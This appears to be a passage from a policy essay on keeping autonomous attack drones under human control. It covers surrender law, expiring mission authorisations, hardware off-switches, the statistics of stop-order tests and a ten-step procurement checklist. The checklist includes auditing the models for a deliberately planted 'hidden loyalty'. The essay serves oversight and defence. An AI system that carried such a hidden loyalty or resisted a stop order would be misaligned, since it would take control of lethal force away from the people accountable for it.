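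Even a strong protocol might not cover a coup. The convention applies to armed conflicts, including civil wars, but not to riots and other unrest below that level. If a president's drones surrounded parliament and nobody fought back, domestic law would have to deal with it.

### Accepting surrender and ending the mission

The laws of war forbid denying quarter, which means ordering that there will be no survivors or fighting on that basis. The Hague Regulations of 1907 already banned declaring that no quarter would be given. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions protects anyone who clearly shows an intention to surrender or is helpless from wounds, as long as they do not keep fighting or try to escape. The United States has not ratified the 1977 text but accepts the ban on denying quarter. A commander who ordered drones that could not recognise surrender to attack everyone in a valley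 would arguably break that ban, even without declaring that there would be no survivors.

People have already surrendered to machines, but with humans watching. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers on an island off Kuwait signalled their surrender to an unarmed American drone, and its operators on a battleship understood. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had taken Russian prisoners using only remotely operated drones and ground robots. Having a human in control doesn't guarantee that a surrender will be accepted. According to US military logs that WikiLeaks published, two Iraqis tried to surrender to an American helicopter in February 2007, and the crew killed them both after a military lawyer advised that nobody could surrender to an aircraft.

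An automated force needs a way to accept surrenders that does not depend on software reading every gesture correctly. The attacker can announce a route, a time and a simple signal, such as walking unarmed along a marked road, and bar its weapons from firing there. If people elsewhere seem to be surrendering, the drones should hold fire and send video to a person. Some enemies will fake surrender, which is a war crime, so human troops or unarmed robots should approach first. Testers should stage sincere and fake surrenders in darkness and smoke, with some participants acting wounded and others unaware of the signal. They should count how often the drones would have fired on people surrendering and how often the drones would have treated a fake surrender as sincere.

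The forum post *postmodern warfare* notes that soldiers also stop fighting because they are afraid, and raises the concern that military leaders will design AI with no provision for de-escalating. One such provision would be to let each drone attack only while it holds a valid authorisation, lasting say six hours, and otherwise have it fly home or shut down. If headquarters were destroyed, or the ruler died without naming a successor, the attacks would end within six hours.

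The law on landmines provides a precedent for expiry. Under another protocol of the same convention, at least 90% of the anti-personnel mines that an army scatters from aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days. The mines must also have a backup mechanism, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days.

An enemy who jams the renewals can disarm the force by waiting for its authorisations to expire. Longer authorisations reduce that danger but let the killing go on longer after a ceasefire. A reasonable compromise is for attack missions to expire quickly while weapons that shoot down incoming missiles keep working for days without renewal. Whoever issues the renewals also gains power, since a plotter could disarm the loyal brigades by withholding theirs. Several offices should therefore be able to renew defensive missions.

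For emergencies, Forethought recommends a remote off-switch that people control and that doesn't depend on a neural network behaving as intended. A separate circuit could cut power to the weapon whatever its main software was doing. Stopping an attack should also take fewer people than starting one. An army might require two officials to launch an attack and let any one of five halt it. Each additional person who can stop the force is another target for an enemy, so the stop order needs its own keys. An inspector should test whether the order can be forged.

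If 300 drones all obey a stop order in a test, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Some of those trials need to include jamming, damaged antennas and outdated software, because these problems may cause drones that passed in good conditions to all fail together.

### A checklist for one drone brigade

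Suppose a democratic government wants to buy a brigade of 600 attack drones, each with a range of 80 kilometres, and base it 50 kilometres from the capital.

1. Work out what a captor could do. All 600 drones could reach parliament, so the government bases 500 of them 300 kilometres away. It keeps a human air-defence regiment near the capital that can defeat the other 100.
2. Put the limits in the budget law. The legislature pays for the drones only if the army accepts joint authorization, outside audits and a ban on attacks against citizens at home.
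3. Choose the suppliers. Two AI developers each provide the software for 300 drones, and the contracts give auditors access to training data and code. The auditors also look for servers, maps and components that both systems share.
4. Audit the models and store their fingerprints. A separate team plants a hidden loyalty in a copy, and if the auditors miss it, the army delays the purchase.
5. Divide the keys. Each of six officers can command 100 drones. Using more than 100, or any within 100 kilometres of the capital, takes two of three officials, one of whom the legislature appoints.
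6. Rehearse the failures. Inspectors send a forged order, an old order and an unlawful one, stage surrenders and destroy the headquarters on paper. They also stop all 600 drones in flight. If every drone obeys, the failure rate could still be about 0.5%, or three drones, so they repeat the test in worse conditions.
7. Limit each mission. In a war, an officer signs an order to attack military trucks along 12 kilometres of road for six hours, and a military lawyer receives any refusal by the drones.
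8. Make surrender possible. The brigade broadcasts the safe route and the signal before the attack, and a person watches the video from that route throughout.
9. Stop and count. At the ceasefire, the brigade sends the stop order by radio and satellite and cancels the mission keys. If 597 drones report back, it publishes the last known positions of the missing three and warns people to stay away.
10. Test again after every software update, starting with the stop order. The brigade stays on the ground until it passes.
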